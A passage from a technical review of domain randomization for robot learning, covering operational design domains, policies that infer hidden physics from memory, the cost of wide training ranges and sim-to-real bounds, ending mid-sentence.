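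A formula used for optical links, 1.076·R^0.67 decibels per kilometre for rainfall rate R, implies that moderate rain removes only about 2 to 5 percent of the light over 50 metres. Simulating rain as a grey haze would therefore leave out drops on the lens, spray from lorries and reflections on wet asphalt, which probably affect the camera image more. Representing all of these as random noise is another assumption, and a poor one for a drop that covers the same part of the image for several seconds.

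The stopping distance follows from the other values:

distance = v·t + v² / (2·μ·g)

Here v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act, μ the coefficient of friction and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 kilometres per hour, v is 13.9 metres per second. With μ = 0.4, the car travels 6.9 metres before braking and 24.6 metres while braking, about 32 metres in total. It would have to slow to about 38 kilometres per hour to stop within the 19 metres it needs at 50 on a dry road. The software should calculate the stopping distance rather than sample it separately, which could combine a slippery road with an impossibly short stop.

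The European Commission's rules contain a similar assumption. Their formula for the time a car with belted passengers needs to avoid a collision when another vehicle cuts in uses a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared. The rules require cars to meet the resulting limits "independently of environmental conditions", but tyres can produce that deceleration on a level road only if the friction coefficient is at least 0.61. On more than two-thirds of the wet-road range above, a car that starts braking only when the other vehicle cuts in can't meet the limits at any speed. It would have to brake earlier or steer around the other vehicle.

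The clause also doesn't specify how much of the training should take place in rain. If rain makes up 1 percent of the simulations and returns run from 0 to 100, a policy that fails completely in rain loses at most one point on average. The designer could match the share of rain to the local climate, or make rain more common so that the policy is trained on enough of it.

### Writing the distribution as a program

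A table of separate limits can't easily express that heavier rain makes the road more slippery and the image noisier. Fremont, Dreossi and colleagues (2019) created a programming language, Scenic, in which a program describes a whole distribution of scenes. The rain clause might become a short program with these instructions, paraphrased in English:

1. Draw the rainfall between 2.5 and 7.6 millimetres per hour.
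2. Draw the friction between 0.4 and an upper limit that falls from 0.7 to 0.6 as the rainfall increases.
3. Raise the camera noise with the rainfall, from 1 to 4 percent.
4. Put the car on a road, pointing within 5 degrees of the direction of traffic, at 30 to 60 kilometres per hour.
5. Put another car 20 to 40 metres ahead.
6. Require that the first car can see the second.

The software samples a scene and discards it if it doesn't meet the requirement. Because friction and noise both depend on rainfall, a policy can learn that a noisy image often means a slippery road. Sampling friction and noise independently would remove that cue, just as it would remove the link between how rubber looks and how it grips.

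Requirements need care because they also change the weights. Suppose the designer requires that the car can stop within 30 metres, to avoid scenes where a crash is inevitable. With friction at 0.4, this discards every scene above 49 kilometres per hour, or 38 percent of the speeds in the program. With friction at 0.7, it discards none. Slippery roads therefore become rarer in training, although nobody has changed the friction range.

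Fremont and colleagues used Scenic to improve a network that detects cars in images. They replaced 5 percent of its training images with scenes of partly overlapping cars, which it had detected poorly. The retrained network detected overlapping cars better and did no worse on ordinary images. This shows that it is useful to be able to specify a difficult case precisely, but not that a distribution derived from an ODD transfers better to real roads. The argument for declaring conditions first rests mainly on accountability, and has less experimental support than the arguments for ADR or for measurement.

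### An ODD compared with a range table

After the translation, the designer has two documents that mention rain but serve different purposes.

| | ODD | Randomization ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | says where the machine may work | say what the policy practises on |
| Typical entries | rain, type of road, time of day | friction, mass, delay, camera noise |
| Exclusions | explicit, such as "no snow" | implied by the limits |
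| Probabilities | usually none | one for every value, even if only "uniform" |
| Owner | the manufacturer, under EU rules | often nobody in particular |
| During operation | the vehicle monitors the conditions | usually no check |
| Outside the limits | hand over control or stop safely | no prescribed response |

The ranges should often extend beyond the ODD. ASAM, which develops standards for vehicle testing, gives the example of a motorway system whose ODD includes only dry conditions. If a shower begins, the system still has to slow down and stop on a wet road, so it needs some practice in rain. ISO also recommends tests outside the ODD, to make sure that nobody can misuse the system there. Training may also include conditions such as checkerboard walls, or the extreme gravity that ADR reached, for reasons unrelated to the job. An operator who assumed the system could be used anywhere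 in these ranges would therefore use the motorway system in rain.

In other respects, the operational design domain (ODD) is broader than the randomization ranges. It may include every road in a city, while the ranges cover only the frictions and layouts that someone thought to simulate. A designer can find such gaps by recording a reason for each range. The reason may be a clause of the ODD, a measurement error, or a feature the policy should ignore. Any clause without a matching range, and any range without a reason, then needs review.

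The hidden parameters are harder to connect. A car can detect rain, but it usually can't measure friction until it brakes or slips. For a parameter like the damping of a robot hand's joints, an ODD can use observable substitutes, such as a temperature range and a maximum number of hours since the last tendon change. These substitutes are meaningful only if someone measures how much the damping varies within those limits. The designer can then set the training range from those measurements, which combines writing the operating conditions down with measuring the robot.

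### A crash outside the intended conditions

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. The driver had switched on Autopilot, a partial automation system, about ten seconds earlier. Neither the driver nor the system took evasive action.

Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic, but the software let drivers turn it on there. In its 2020 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, and listed Tesla's failure to limit the system to its intended conditions as a contributing factor. Tesla had argued that such limits don't apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them.

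The crossing lorry was a foreseeable hazard, and a map could have shown that the road had junctions. Writing down the intended conditions was not enough, because nothing prevented the car from operating outside them. The European rules address this for fully automated vehicles by requiring the vehicle to detect when it reaches the limits of its intended conditions and respond. Those rules would not have covered Autopilot, because it relied on an attentive driver.

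### Unlisted conditions, coarse attributes and combinations

Critics can fairly object that nobody can list everything a machine will meet. A written ODD would have kept Sadeghi and Levine's drone away from the glass door only if the ODD's author had thought of reflective doors. ISO accepts that no practical ODD covers every attribute or event in the place where the machine is used, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback manoeuvre. An author can also forbid everything that the ODD doesn't explicitly permit. This rule settles who is responsible when the drone meets an unexpected door, but the drone still has to detect the door. Learned detectors of unfamiliar conditions may help, as a later section explains.

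The rain example supports another objection, that ODD attributes are too coarse to determine the physics. With worn tyres on a polished road, friction might be 0.3 in rain that still counts as moderate. The stopping distance would then be about 40 metres, well above the range used in training. More detailed attributes for tyres and surfaces would reduce the gap, as would a safety margin on friction, but neither would remove it, because the vehicle can't observe every detail that affects friction. Still, the written chain of assumptions lets a reviewer find the one that failed, which a friction range copied from an earlier paper does not.

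Combinations are the most difficult problem. An ODD with ten attributes and four possible values for each has just over a million combinations, and a system that responds safely to each value separately may not respond safely to every combination. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that replies were delayed and some of the waiting cars added to the traffic jams, a problem that a test of one car at one dark signal would not have revealed.

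An ODD can describe some combinations of conditions with conditional clauses. UN guidance may also draw attention to them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarizes a proposal to recognize dependencies between attribute values as well as between attributes. The European Commission requires test scenarios for vehicles that depend on remote staff to include failures of the remote service. That rule would direct a manufacturer towards a case like San Francisco's, but someone would still have to think of hundreds of cars requesting help at once.

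## Does the policy ignore a varied parameter or infer it?

A designer who derives training conditions from a written rain clause may get friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.7. The clause allows the car to keep a long distance on every road, or to detect a slippery road from the first slip and keep a long distance only there. Researchers who give their policies a memory therefore argue that a range specifies what the policy must be able to infer, rather than invariance.

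### The cart with a memory

In the worked example, the cart's error follows x′ = a·x + u, and the controller with a fixed gain of 1.6 uses only the current error. A controller that also remembers the previous error and its own last correction can calculate a:

a = (x′ − u) / x

Suppose that a = 1 and the error starts at 1. The controller has no information about a yet, so it applies the compromise, u = −1.6, and the error becomes −0.6. The formula then gives a = (−0.6 + 1.6)/1 = 1. From now on the controller can apply u = −a·x, which is 0.6 at this step, and the error drops to 0.

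| Value of a | Error after two steps, fixed gain of 1.6 | Error after one step, with memory | Error after two steps, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.36 | −0.6 | 0 |
| 2.4 | 0.64 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 1.21 | 1.1 | 0 |

A policy with memory can also handle ranges too wide for any fixed gain. If a lies between 0 and 4, the best fixed gain is 2, and at either end of the range the error doubles at every step, reaching 1,024 times its initial size after ten steps. With memory, the error at most doubles at the first step and disappears at the second.

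The width of the range still matters at the first step, when the controller has to act without knowing a. A wider range allows a larger error before the controller can correct itself. This early error hardly matters for a cart, but it may make a robot hand drop the object.

Noise makes a harder to estimate when the cart starts near its mark. If the second reading is typically off by 0.1, the estimate of a is off by about 0.1 when the cart starts at an error of 1, but by about 1 when it starts at 0.1. Always guessing 1.6 would give an error with a standard deviation of only 0.46, so the controller should ignore the estimate when the cart starts close to its mark. A cart resting exactly on the mark provides no information about a.

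### Why the best policy uses its history

Chen and colleagues made the general argument for giving the policy memory. They model domain randomization as a latent Markov decision process, in which the software draws one simulated world at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, without revealing which one. The best policy for a single known world needs only the current state, but when the world is hidden, the best action generally depends on the history too, because earlier steps provide evidence about which world was drawn.

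They bound the sim-to-real gap by comparing the policy that domain randomization finds with one they construct by hand. When the simulated worlds are clearly distinct, the hand-built policy first visits situations where they behave differently, eliminates the worlds that don't fit what it observes, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose the hand-built policy loses at most C in each of M worlds, compared with the best policy for that world. Domain randomization looks for the policy with the highest average return, so that policy's losses over all M worlds add up to at most M·C, and its loss in the real one can't exceed that total. A memoryless policy can't eliminate worlds this way, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

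The theorem is a strong reason to give a policy memory when the right action depends on something hidden. It doesn't show that a trained policy uses its memory this way, because it assumes that training finds the best possible policy. It also bounds how much performance that policy loses but doesn't describe how it behaves, and Chen and colleagues write that they don't know exactly what the optimal policy does.

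### Evidence from a puck and a cube

Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on their puck-pushing arm. Their main policy was a recurrent network, which passes a summary of the past from each step to the next. It succeeded in 89 percent of 28 attempts on the real robot, while a memoryless policy trained with the same randomization succeeded in 67 percent of 12. A third policy, which received a short window of past states and actions, succeeded in 70 percent of 20. These results favour memory, but not decisively. If memory made no difference, the recurrent policy would still beat the memoryless one by at least this much about one time in ten. The memoryless policy's fairly good result makes sense because the arm can correct a bad first push.

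OpenAI looked for inference more directly in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. The team ran 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand only had to flip the cube, up to 50 times in a row. In the trials that reached 50 flips, the first flip took about 5.6 seconds on average and later ones about 4. The team timed only these trials because those with difficult physics tend to end early, so including them would have skewed the averages for later flips toward easier physics. The hand was also most likely to fail early on.

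The team then interfered with some trials after the tenth and thirtieth flips:

- Erasing the policy's memory made the next flip slower, and the times then fell again, although the physics had stayed the same. The slowdown was smaller than at the start of a trial, because the cube was already in a good position in the hand. Part of the initial improvement of 1.6 seconds therefore probably comes from a better grip and not from information about the physics.
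- Redrawing the physics while keeping the memory also slowed the hand down, and caused more failures than erasing the memory did. An outdated estimate can be worse than none, as for the cart whose a changed after a repair.
- Disabling a random finger joint made failures much more likely at first and then gradually less so. The policy never quite caught up with its performance in trials where the joint was broken from the beginning. OpenAI suggests that the memory may have settled on some information too firmly, or that the policy needed more time.

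OpenAI trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict from the policy's memory whether a parameter was above or below its average. At the start of a trial, the probe was right about half the time, no better than guessing. As the hand manipulated the cube, the probe's accuracy rose to over 80 percent for the cube's size but stayed between 50 and 60 percent for its mass, even though the heaviest cubes weighed more than four times as much as the lightest.

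OpenAI's explanation is that size affects face turns more than mass does. The block-turning policy, which tosses its block to flip it, stored more about mass. So the same policy can infer one parameter and largely ignore another, even though both varied over wide ranges.

The information about size was also coarse. When the probe classified size into eight equal intervals, its uncertainty fell from 3 bits to about 2, equivalent to narrowing eight equally likely intervals to four. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the policy stores only as much as the task requires. For the block, probe accuracy on size after 4.8 seconds rose from 68 percent in the policy with the narrowest ADR ranges to 83 percent in the one with the widest. This is consistent with wider ranges encouraging inference, but the policies trained on them had also trained for longer.

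A probe can show that information is present in the memory, but not that the policy acts on it. The policy receives the positions of the fingertips, which are further apart around a larger cube, so a memory of recent finger positions would reveal the cube's size even if the policy didn't use it. Erasing the memory gives better evidence of use, but it removes everything at once, including whatever the policy had stored about the cube's recent motion. Together the tests are good evidence that this policy adapts to its physics in general, but weaker evidence that it adapts to any single parameter.

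### Designs that separate the estimate from the action

Some researchers design the inference into the system instead of relying on it to emerge during training. In *Preparing for the Unknown*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2017) trained a policy that receives the true simulator parameters as an extra input, and a second network that estimates those parameters from the last three steps of motion. On an unfamiliar robot, the estimates replace the true values.

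The policy and estimator did badly together at first. The estimator had learned only from runs in which the policy received correct values, so its first mistake led to motions it had never seen, which caused further mistakes. Yu and colleagues fixed this by running the policy on the estimator's guesses and retraining the estimator on the results, with the true values as targets. After a few rounds, the pair performed almost as well as the policy given the true values.

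Their clearest test used a simulated one-legged hopper on a track with a friction of 0.9 except between 20 and 30 metres. When friction there was 0.55, the friction estimates followed the change. A policy that kept receiving 0.9 did worse on that stretch, so the hopper needed the updated value. But even with the true value, the hopper did well only at frictions of about 0.6 and above, although training covered 0.3 to 1.0. All these experiments were in simulation.

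Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, applied a similar idea to a real four-legged robot, Unitree's A1. Their method, Rapid Motor Adaptation, works as follows:

1. In simulation, an encoder network receives 17 numbers that describe the robot's situation: the mass and position of its load, the strength of each of its 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the ground. It compresses them into 8 numbers.
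2. A policy receives those 8 numbers together with the robot's current state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together. This pair is the teacher.
3. A second network, the student, learns to produce the same 8 numbers from the last half second of states and actions. As in Yu and colleagues' method, it trains on runs controlled by its own imperfect estimates.
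4. On the real robot, the student updates its estimate ten times a second, and the policy uses the latest one to choose an action a hundred times a second.

The method works because the joints don't move exactly as commanded, and the discrepancy depends on the load, the motors and the ground. Kumar and colleagues compared the method in simulation with policies that ignored this discrepancy or used it differently. Each figure below is an average over three training runs, with 1,000 episodes per run.

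| Policy | Episodes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Receives the true 8 numbers | 76.2% |
| Estimates the 8 numbers (Rapid Motor Adaptation) | 73.5% |
| Trained on the same ranges without the 8 numbers | 62.4% |
| Estimates the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |

Estimating the parameters recovered about four-fifths of the difference between a policy that ignored them and one that received full information. This is better evidence than the puck experiment because the comparison uses many more attempts, and the policies have the same architecture and reward.

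The last row is more surprising, since estimating the physical parameters did worse than estimating nothing. Kumar and colleagues point out that several parameters can have identical effects on the motion, so recent history isn't enough to tell them apart. A heavy load and weak motors, for example, might both make the legs sag. The 8 numbers only need to capture how the robot should change its movements. The same change may suit both causes, so the robot can adapt without estimating each parameter correctly.

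The team tested the real robot on an oiled plastic sheet with its feet wrapped in plastic, and it crossed in 90 percent of runs. In a recorded run, two of the 8 numbers changed when the feet began to slip and stayed changed after the robot regained its rhythm, which suggests that they represented the slippery surface and not just the stumble. The robot also carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight. With the student switched off, the same policy mostly stopped moving forward above 8 kilograms. That drop is weak evidence about how a policy trained to ignore the load would perform, because the tested policy had trained with an input that it no longer received. To avoid damaging the robot, the team didn't use it to test the policy trained without the 8 numbers.

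Choosing which 17 numbers to give the teacher is a further design decision that a table of ranges doesn't record. Kumar and colleagues also randomized the stiffness and damping of the joint controllers but left both out of the teacher's input. The student never learned to estimate them, so the policy mostly had to tolerate that variation. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization* (2025) explicitly separates the variation it reveals to the policy from the variation it hides. It varies the sizes, masses and motors of simulated robots and gives the policy all the values so that it can adapt to them. It then alters the values slightly without revealing the changes, to make the policy robust. At deployment, somebody has to supply the description of the robot, and the policy only has to tolerate the errors in it.

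### Longer memories and exploratory movements

Half a second of memory is enough for a policy to detect a slip, but not to work out how to walk in an unfamiliar body. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels. The policy's memory can reach back about 18 seconds and continues after a fall, so it can use what happened in one attempt during the next.

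They tested it in simulation on ten commercial and research robots that were not in the training set. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure progress towards a target.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer, without practice | 0.96 |
| Receives a description of the body, short memory | 0.78 |
| Ordinary recurrent network, same training | 0.37 |

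The policy with a long memory thus did better than the one with a short memory and an explicit description of the body. A recurrent network can also carry information for a long time in principle, so the comparison with it concerns the type of network as much as memory, and it shows that memory does not guarantee good adaptation.

Liu and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the network while it controlled four variants of a humanoid. The activity was similar for all four during the first second and had separated into distinct clusters by the fifth. When they locked the wheels of a real robot while it was rolling, it switched to walking, and it went back to rolling when they unlocked them. In another demonstration, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked steadily on its third. The team gives no success rates for these demonstrations,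 and adapting after a fall would be a poor option for a robot carrying something fragile.

Some parameters remain hidden however long the memory is, because the task's movements don't reveal them, just as a cart on its mark reveals nothing about a. A robot that must send a puck to a target with one strike learns about the friction only after the strike, which is too late. *Poke and Strike* (2025) trains a separate policy for this case, which makes exploratory movements to uncover the object's physical properties. *Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) trains several expert policies for different parameter values and switches among them as the robot runs, since one policy may struggle to learn a large range. Both methods treat the range as a set of possibilities to distinguish.

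### How often the value changes

Even a perfect estimate is useless if the value has changed by the next step. Suppose the software redraws the cart's a with probability p before each step, from the same uniform range of 0.8 to 2.4. The controller can calculate what a was during the last step, and the gain that minimizes the mean squared error after the next one is

gain = (1 − p) · (last value of a) + p · 1.6

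The table shows the gain after the controller has observed a = 2.4. The last column gives the mean squared error, over all values of a, after one more step from an error of 1.

| Chance of a redraw at each step | Gain after observing a = 2.4 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.32 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.21 |

The best controller relies entirely on its estimate when a is fixed, but ignores the estimate and returns to the fixed gain of 1.6 when a is redrawn at every step. The limits are the same in every row, so the redraw schedule alone determines whether this range calls for adaptation or tolerance. A reader can't tell which from a range table that omits the schedule.

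Rapid Motor Adaptation falls between the two extremes. Its training redrew the parameters with a probability of 0.004 per step, or about once every 2.5 seconds. The student's history covers only half a second, so most histories came entirely from the current parameters. In testing, Kumar and colleagues redrew them more often, about once a second. *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale* changes the whole body about once every 10 seconds. Yu and colleagues never changed friction within a training run, yet their estimator could still follow a change, presumably because a window of three steps soon contains no outdated data. A longer memory provides more evidence but can also retain outdated evidence, as may have happened with OpenAI's robot hand after a joint broke.

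For visual parameters, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* compared two schedules in March 2026. It trained policies for a two-armed robot on simulated demonstrations in which one visual factor changed either once per episode or at every frame. The table shows their success rates on the real robot, averaged over five tasks.

| Factor | Redrawn once per episode | Redrawn at every frame |
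|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 20.8% | 26.7% |
| Background | 15.4% | 21.0% |
| Lighting | 12.9% | 13.7% |

The gains for the background ranged from 1.9 to 12.9 percentage points across tasks. The researchers kept the table height and the positions of irrelevant objects fixed within each episode, because changing them midway could make the planned movement impossible.

The argument about the cart doesn't explain these gains. The policy in this study acts on the current image and an instruction, with no memory of earlier images, so it could not have inferred anything from a background that stayed the same over time. A more likely explanation is that each task had only 100 demonstrations, few enough for a network to associate each background with a particular sequence of movements. The researchers also think that frame-by-frame changes prevent overfitting to static scenes. The same schedule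 could hurt a policy with memory. Such a policy might otherwise use several images to work out where a slightly misplaced camera is, but it can't do so if the camera moves at every frame.

### Telling the responses apart

Neither the randomization range nor the presence of memory shows whether a policy has learned to ignore a parameter or infer it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that the memories of many recurrent policies settle into stable cycles as the robot repeats a movement. These cycles suppress irrelevant variation in the surroundings, and their shape corresponds to the policy's behaviour. A policy can therefore use its memory to ignore some things as well as to keep track of others.

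A test of whether a policy infers a parameter has to hold the current observation constant and vary only the past, because a policy's actions can change with a parameter it doesn't infer. A cart controller with a fixed gain, for example, makes different corrections when the parameter a changes because the errors are different. In a simulator, a researcher can run the policy in two worlds that differ in one parameter, save its memory from each, and run it from each memory in the same situation. At an error of 1, a fixed-gain controller applies −1.6 after either world, while an adapting controller applies −0.8 after a world with a = 0.8 and −2.4 after one with a = 2.4. For a walking robot, the two memories should come from the same point in the stride, or the difference in action may only reflect which foot is in the air.

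If the policy takes the same actions when the parameter changes, comparing it with a policy trained for one value of the parameter can show whether ignoring the parameter is harmless or a compromise that reduces performance.

| What the policy has learned | Next action with memories from two worlds | Compared with a policy trained for one value |
|---|---|---|
| To ignore a nuisance variable | the same | equally good |
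| To compromise | the same | worse |
| To adapt | different | worse at first, then nearly as good |

The published experiments cover parts of this procedure. Kumar and colleagues compared their policy with one that received full information, and OpenAI erased its policy's memory, but both varied many parameters together. It is still unclear whether OpenAI's policy ignores the cube's mass. The probe's accuracy of 50 to 60 percent suggests that it mostly does, but a small probe can miss information that the policy uses. Swapping the policy's memory between runs with a 36-gram cube and a 158-gram cube, the ends of the training range, would show whether mass affects its next action. If mass has no effect, comparing the policy with one trained only on the heavy cube would show whether ignoring mass makes the hand slower or more likely to drop the cube.

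## What does a wider range cost?

Roboticists who favour wide ranges expect them to reduce performance only slightly, because a capable policy can prepare for a heavy cube without handling a light one any worse. Those who measure the system before choosing ranges expect a robot to perform worse when it is trained to tolerate conditions it never meets. For example, randomized physics lowered the top speed of Xie and colleagues' quadruped from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second.

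A policy trained over a wide range can perform worse on a given machine than a specialist, a policy trained for that machine alone. Caution can cause this loss, because the policy with the best average over many machines is usually not the best for any one of them, and more training can't fix that. Poor training can also cause it, because learning under wide ranges is harder and may stop well short of the best available policy. Even if the finished policy is as good as a specialist, training it over a wide range may take far more computation.

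### Three sets of ranges for a humanoid

In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies with memory for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 centimetres tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. They compared three sets of ranges. The table below shows four rows from those sets, along with the resulting error in forward speed.

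| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass of each link, relative to standard | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Torque per unit of motor current | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Added joint damping (N·m·s/rad) | 0 to 1.5 | 0 to 2.9 | 0 to 4.0 |
| Delay (ms) | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 15 |
| Error in forward speed (m/s) | 0.345 | 0.201 | 0.265 |

Errors in sideways and turning speed hardly differed. The reference error matches one that Cha and colleagues report for a test in a second simulator, with standard parameter values and a commanded speed of 0.8 metres per second. The whole comparison was therefore presumably run in that simulator, not on the robot. This would explain why the narrow ranges did worst, since the two simulators compute motion differently and a policy trained with little variation performed badly after the change.

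The error was about a third higher with the wide ranges than with the reference ranges. Cha and colleagues attribute this to conservative behaviour, but unfinished training could also explain it, if the wide policy received their standard 10,000 updates and needed more. They also widened nearly every range at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate which parameter raised the error, and they don't report how much the wide ranges helped under harder conditions.

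Their own method shows that more variation need not reduce precision. It replaces most of the physical ranges with small random neural networks that disturb the joints by up to 50 newton-metres, similar to the random networks OpenAI used with its robot hand. In the nominal test, the forward velocity error was 0.134 metres per second, compared with 0.201 for the reference ranges. In conditions beyond the training limits, the policy succeeded in 98.4 percent of simulated attempts, compared with 89.5 percent for the reference ranges. Half of the simulated robots received no such disturbances, so much of the training was on a nearly standard machine. A designer can therefore limit the loss of precision from rare conditions by giving them less weight in training, without narrowing any range.

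### The price of caution, calculated exactly

In linear-quadratic control, the next state depends linearly on the current state and the correction, and the cost is quadratic in both. Nguyen-Le and Matni study the randomized version, where a controller's cost on each system has an exact formula and training minimizes the average cost across systems.

The cart fits this setting after two additions. A random disturbance with a variance of 1 hits it at every step, and it pays for the square of each correction as well as the square of each error. With a fixed gain k, its long-run average cost per step is

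cost(k, a) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (a − k)²)

as long as a − k lies between −1 and 1. Otherwise the cost is infinite. If a is uniform between 1 − w and 1 + w, the average also has a closed form:

average cost = (1 + k²)/(2w) · [artanh(1 + w − k) − artanh(1 − w − k)]

Here artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For several ranges, the table shows the gain that minimizes this average and the cost of using that gain on a cart with a = 1.

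| Training range of a | Best gain | Cost when a = 1 | Extra cost | The gain fails from a = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 1 | 0.62 | 1.618 | – | 1.62 |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.64 | 1.620 | 0.1% | 1.64 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.76 | 1.671 | 3% | 1.76 |
| 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.92 | 1.862 | 15% | 1.92 |

The gains are lower than in the earlier examples because corrections now add to the cost. The last range is four times as wide as the one from 0.8 to 1.2, but its extra cost is about 150 times as large. A small range barely changes the best gain, and the cost curve is nearly flat around its minimum, so widening the range slightly adds almost no cost. Widening it further raises the cost quickly. Two engineers could therefore draw opposite conclusions from honest experiments on the same cart if one tried the narrow ranges in this table and the other tried the wide ones.

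The 15 percent comes from using a fixed gain. A controller with memory could estimate a from the cart's motion and bring its long-run cost close to 1.618 under any of these ranges, with extra cost only while it learns. The walking policies of Kumar and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are consistent with this. They inferred what they needed and performed nearly as well as policies that had full information or had trained on the test robot.

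### Fixed ranges and gradual widening

The cart also shows why wide ranges make training harder. A learning algorithm needs a starting gain that keeps every cart in the range stable, because otherwise the average cost is infinite and doesn't indicate which way to adjust the gain. Any starting gain between 0.2 and 1.8 works for the range from 0.8 to 1.2, but the range from 0.2 to 1.8 requires one between 0.8 and 1.2.

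Nguyen-Le and Matni avoid this problem by starting with a damped version of every system, in which errors die out without any control, and removing the damping in stages. They prove that training then approaches the best controller, but only if the systems are extremely similar. For a cart near a = 1, their condition would limit a to a range about one millionth wide. They call such conditions very restrictive. In practice, their method also worked for a pole on a cart with lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres, so the theorem's condition is much stricter than the method needs.

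For neural networks, the evidence on training is experimental. OpenAI reported in 2018 that a policy controlling its robot hand needed about 3 years of simulated experience without randomization to learn to turn a block, and about 100 years with randomization to do equally well. The team later trained policies from scratch on fixed ranges of different widths and found that training took longer on wider ranges. Widening the ranges gradually avoided much of the delay.

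Comparing a policy trained on gradually widened ranges with one trained on the full ranges from the start helps to separate the effects of caution from those of training difficulty. Both policies face the same ranges in the end, so caution should reduce their performance equally. If one reaches the same performance much sooner, the other's slow progress was a training problem. In an extreme case, Tiboni and colleagues' box-pushing experiment, training on the full ranges from the start failed completely.

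For gradual widening, Lee advises keeping some of the earlier, easier cases in training, since the policy may otherwise forget them, and checking that the final distribution covers the intended conditions. OpenAI's version keeps earlier cases automatically because its widened ranges still contain the calibrated values.

More variation doesn't always need much more computation. Nguyen-Le and Matni compared training on eight fixed pole lengths with drawing eight new ones at every step. Training with new draws took 40.5 seconds instead of 33.1 and produced better controllers that varied less between runs. However, the extra time came from sampling the same range more thoroughly, not from widening it. Training computation isn't repeated when the robot is in use, so a company running one policy on many robots can justify a wider range than a laboratory that retrains after every repair.

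### A bound that grows with the number of simulators

The limit that Chen and colleagues proved for the sim-to-real gap also depends on N, the number of candidate simulators that training draws from uniformly:

gap ≤ constant · D · √(N³ · H · log(N·H))

H is the episode length in steps, and D limits how many steps, on average, it takes to get from any state to any other. Doubling N multiplies the bound by about 2.8.

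A factor of √N in this growth comes from having to learn which simulator matches the real machine. The remaining factor of N comes from averaging, because the trained policy's total loss across the N simulators could all occur in the matching one, making its loss there N times the average.

The bound is too loose to predict how much performance an actual robot would lose from a wider range. Suppose the constant is 1, D is 10 steps and there are only 10 simulators. The bound then exceeds H, the largest possible loss, and so guarantees nothing unless an episode lasts longer than about 1.7 million steps (over four and a half hours at 100 actions per second).

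Some growth is unavoidable, though. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any policy, there is a set of N worlds, one of them the real machine, for which the policy's gap is at least of order √(D·N·H). In the easier case, where every pair of worlds differs clearly somewhere, Fickinger and colleagues tightened the upper bound so that it grows with N³·log(N·H). This bound hardly depends on episode length, but doubling N still raises it about eightfold.

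N counts simulators regardless of how much they differ. A hundred almost identical friction values count as a hundred simulators, and a continuous range contains infinitely many. For continuous ranges, Chen and colleagues divide by the probability p that a random draw lands close to the real machine. Doubling the width of one uniform range around the true value halves p. Doubling five such ranges, if they are independent, divides p by 32, so the main term of the bound grows at least 32-fold. This gives some mathematical support for measuring the machine before randomizing. If a fitted distribution puts half its probability on or very near the real machine, the averaging factor is 2, however many other simulators remain possible.

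The bound assumes that some simulator matches the real machine, that the policy can recover from any state, and that training finds the best policy with memory. It therefore limits how much performance the policy loses by being cautious, but does not account for failed training or the compute required. Measurement could also reduce p if it centred a narrow distribution on the wrong values.

### Cameras, lights and coloured cubes

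*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* examines a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers varied five factors in the simulated scenes, separately and together. The table shows average success on the real robot over five tasks when the simulation redrew each varied factor once per episode.

| What varied in training | Success on the real robot |
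|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Clutter on the table | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Policies trained with every factor varied did best on every task, although the number of demonstrations stayed the same. Varying table height and camera position helped most, presumably because small errors in either shift where the robot reaches. The real tests deliberately varied backgrounds, lighting and clutter, which favoured policies trained on such changes. The published scores leave out familiar, unvaried simulated scenes, so they show the gains from wider variation in the real tests but not any loss in performance it may have caused elsewhere.

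*Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* comes closer to measuring the cost. Its researchers chose each range by training a network to locate three coloured cubes and checking its errors on 250 real photographs, so they didn't need a robot trial for every setting. Two of the factors had a best width:

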